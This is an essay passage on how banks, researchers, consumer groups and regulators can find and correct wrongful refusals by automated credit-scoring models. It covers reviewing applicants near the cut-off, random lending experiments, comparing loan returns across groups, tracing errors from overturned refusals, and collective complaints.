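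New information is most useful for people with little credit history. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes models that use rent and utility payments, or a year of account activity summarised as average income, how much income varies, overdrafts and the money left each month. Such data could show that a self-employed worker with uneven income keeps a reserve and pays every bill. A bank could ask refused applicants near the cut-off for access to their accounts and score them again. It would need their permission, and some would rather not show a lender everything they buy.

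Freiesleben and colleagues give a reason to concentrate on cases near the threshold. Equally good models often disagree about an applicant when all their estimates lie close to it, since small differences then change the decision. But models can also disagree because some estimates are far above the threshold and others far below it. A bank that looks only at its own model's score would miss those applicants if that score was low.

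A second look at applicants near the cut-off also misses large data errors, because the larger the error, the further it moves the score from the cut-off. If the software had lost a digit of the driver's income and recorded €280, he would have scored 504 instead of 580, and nobody would have looked at his file.

Suppose that 3,000 of the 30,000 refusals fall within the band and 300 of those are wrong. Checking all 3,000 takes 1,500 hours and corrects 180, or about eight hours per correction. Review on request takes about five hours per correction in the original example, and the random sample about 17. The second look takes more time per correction than review on request, but it reaches five times as many wrongly refused people.

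### Lending to a few people below the cut-off

A second look can't settle whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and repayment data can be missing for a very large share of applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026), a paper on estimating credit risk, uses public records from LendingClub. In its 2012 data, 46 per cent of the 390,644 applications had scores below 660, and none of those led to a loan. Nobody can learn from these records how such people repay, whatever statistical method they use.

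A lender can find out how refused applicants would have repaid by approving a small random group whatever their scores. Monedo did this with 1,967 applicants for very small loans in Spain, and *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used the results. Of these applicants, 66 per cent fell at least three months behind, compared with 39 per cent of the customers Monedo had accepted in the normal way. The random group included some applicants whom the scorecard would have approved anyway, so the rate among the refused must have been higher than 66 per cent. Monedo historically accepted 20 to 40 per cent of applicants, so roughly three quarters or more of the people it refused would have fallen behind, if the two groups applied under similar conditions.

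Random lending can therefore show that a strict cut-off is justified, but it was expensive for Monedo. The random group produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of normal customers would have. Kozodoi and colleagues use American statistics to put a typical loan of this kind at $375. At that size, the extra defaults would have cost about $200,000 if Monedo recovered nothing.

The random group was also useful for testing reject inference and similar corrections. Only four of the nine methods that Kozodoi and colleagues compared did better overall than leaving refused applicants out, and treating every refused applicant as a bad payer gave the worst scorecard. The larger gain came from judging scorecards on all applicants, not only accepted ones. In a simulation, a scorecard judged only on accepted applicants seemed likely to produce about 1 per cent bad loans but produced 21 per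 cent. Kozodoi and colleagues propose avoiding this mistake by estimating the missing outcomes of refused applicants. Their method doesn't require random lending, but they used the random group to show that it worked.

A bank can limit the cost by making these loans only near the cut-off. In the earlier example, 100 loans just below it would cost the bank a net £3,000. But 100 loans are too few to distinguish a repayment rate of 90 per cent, at which the bank loses money, from one of 94 per cent, at which it makes a profit. With 1,000 loans the bank could tell the two apart, but the loans would cost it about £30,000 if the true rate was 90 per cent. A large bank might easily recover that sum if it found it had been turning away profitable customers like the warehouse worker in Leeds.

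The law and borrowers' interests also set limits. An EU bank could argue that people just below the cut-off meet the Consumer Credit Directive's test of likely repayment, since nine in ten of them repay, but it could hardly argue this for a group in which most would default. Some borrowers may gain nothing from a loan. Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, used a similar random design with marginal small-business owners in Manila and did not find support for the usual claim that such credit raises profits, business scale and household consumption.

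A cheaper way to observe some refused applicants is to see how they repay other lenders, since nobody has to risk money on an experiment. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) does this for American mortgage applicants, more than 90 per cent of whom had at least one other loan on their credit report. But someone who pays a credit card on time might still struggle with a mortgage, and the method leaves out people with no other credit, who are often the hardest to assess.

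Lending to a random group helps the people selected and, if the bank changes its scorecard, later applicants. It does not help the thousands whom the old scorecard refused in the meantime, unless the bank invites them to apply again.

### Comparing groups

A mistake that affects a whole group can be too small to notice in any single file. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, looked for such mistakes in 79,251 personal loans that an American online lending platform made in 2019. Software approved and priced all of them without human involvement.

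They compared the returns on loans to different groups, which should be about the same if the lender sets each interest rate according to the borrower's true risk. If one group's loans earn more, the lender has probably charged that group too much for its risk. Loans to women earned 9.1 per cent a year and loans to men 8.3 per cent. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 per cent, against 8.3 to 8.8 per cent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. So women had paid too much for their risk, and Black borrowers had paid comparatively little.

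A lender may want higher returns on riskier loans, but that does not explain the gaps, because men and Black borrowers were among the riskier groups and their loans should then have earned more. The gaps also remained when the researchers estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer. The likely cause was the platform's risk model. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers built their own model from the same data. It slightly overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk.

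No woman in the data could have discovered this from her own loan, and a reviewer who reopened her file would have found that the software had calculated the price as intended. Comparing profits requires only the payments on each loan and an estimate of each borrower's group. It also avoids a weakness of comparing approval rates, which can differ because the groups differ in creditworthiness.

The comparison leaves out refusals. Coots and colleagues point out that a lender could turn away some minority applicants at random, offer the others fair terms and still pass the test. They also had to infer race from surnames and addresses and gender from first names, and errors in these guesses may hide part of a racial gap.

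The errors that the test finds can be harder to correct than to find. The researchers showed that a model using race and gender would remove them, but American law forbids lenders to use such a model. It would also have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by three percentage points and raised the rate for women by 1.5. A lender would have to look for other data that explain the difference, and such data may not exist.

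### From one overturned refusal to the rest

When a reviewer overturns a refusal, the bank learns about a mistake it may have made many times. If it corrects only that file, any others with the same mistake stay wrong. In the bus driver's case, the software misread a 2 on the payslip as a 1. The bank can fix the fault and have the software read every stored payslip again, or have a second program read them, and then send an employee the files in which the new reading gives a different income.

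Suppose the faulty reader caused 400 of the 1,500 wrong refusals. On the original numbers, about ten of those 400 applicants get their refusals reversed by asking for a review. A search prompted by any of these cases could find the other 390 and raise the total number of corrected refusals from 36 to 426, or 28 per cent of all wrong refusals. The random sample would also help, since it would find about three of the payslip errors on average, and one is enough to start a search. For faults like this, finding at least one case matters more than how many cases a check corrects.

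The bank has to look for files with the same cause of error, and checking those with the nearest scores is a poor way to find them. If one payslip was misread, the other misread payslips may belong to applicants with scores of 610 or 450. If the mistake lies in the model, similarity between applicants is a more useful guide. The counterintuitive explanations that Freiesleben and colleagues analyse are too weak to reverse the applicant's own refusal, but the bank can use them to decide which similar cases to examine.

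Wells Fargo found about 245 more affected customers through such a search, when it widened the review of its mortgage software. But a bank that traces every similar case may owe compensation to hundreds of people who had not complained, and it has little reason to look hard unless a regulator requires it. The search need not take much staff time if a computer can compare the files, but the bank must have kept the original documents and logs. Banks delete many of these after a while, partly because data protection law requires it.

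Tracing doesn't help with errors that have no common cause. The hospital patient's letter is about her own illness, although a bank that receives several such letters could start asking all applicants with a short run of late payments what happened. Tracing also can't find a fault if nobody ever overturns a refusal it caused.

### Complaints on behalf of many customers

A consumer organisation can collect cases that look unremarkable individually. Article 80 of the GDPR lets non-profit bodies complain to a data protection authority on behalf of people who authorise them, and member states may let such bodies act on their own initiative. Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, approved organisations can also take companies to court on behalf of many consumers, including over breaches of the GDPR and the AI Act.

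Such bodies don't have the bank's files, but they can ask customers for theirs. In 2018 two German campaign groups, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation, invited people to donate copies of their SCHUFA records. Journalists at *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed more than 2,000 of them and found people with poor scores whose records contained nothing negative. A single person who wrote to SCHUFA would have had trouble showing that this happened. The donors were volunteers, and probably more suspicious of SCHUFA than most Germans, so the journalists could not tell from these records how common the problem was.

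A collective complaint can also challenge a rule that reviewers have to apply. In Britain, certain consumer bodies can send a financial regulator a "super-complaint", which it must answer within 90 days. The consumer organisation Which? sent one in 2016 about customers whom fraudsters had tricked into transferring money. Their banks generally owed them no refund, so reviewers would usually have upheld the refusals. Britain made refunds mandatory for most such losses in October 2024.

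Courts may require more evidence than a gap in approval rates. In 2022 Bloomberg used public mortgage data to report that Wells Fargo approved a lower share of refinancing applications from Black homeowners than from white ones. Borrowers sued and sought to represent everyone affected. *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* (2025), an article by the litigation consultancy Cornerstone Research, reports that a federal court in California refused on 5 August 2025 to let the case proceed as a class action. The court found that the plaintiffs had shown a gap in refusal rates but had offered no class-wide evidence that Wells Fargo caused it. Public data rarely contain everything a lender considered, so outsiders can often find a suspicious gap but lack the files that would explain it.

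Regulators can demand those files, so a complaint based on a pattern is better sent to them than to a court. If a regulator confirms the fault, it can also order a remedy for people who never asked for one, as the CFPB did for Bank of America's cardholders.
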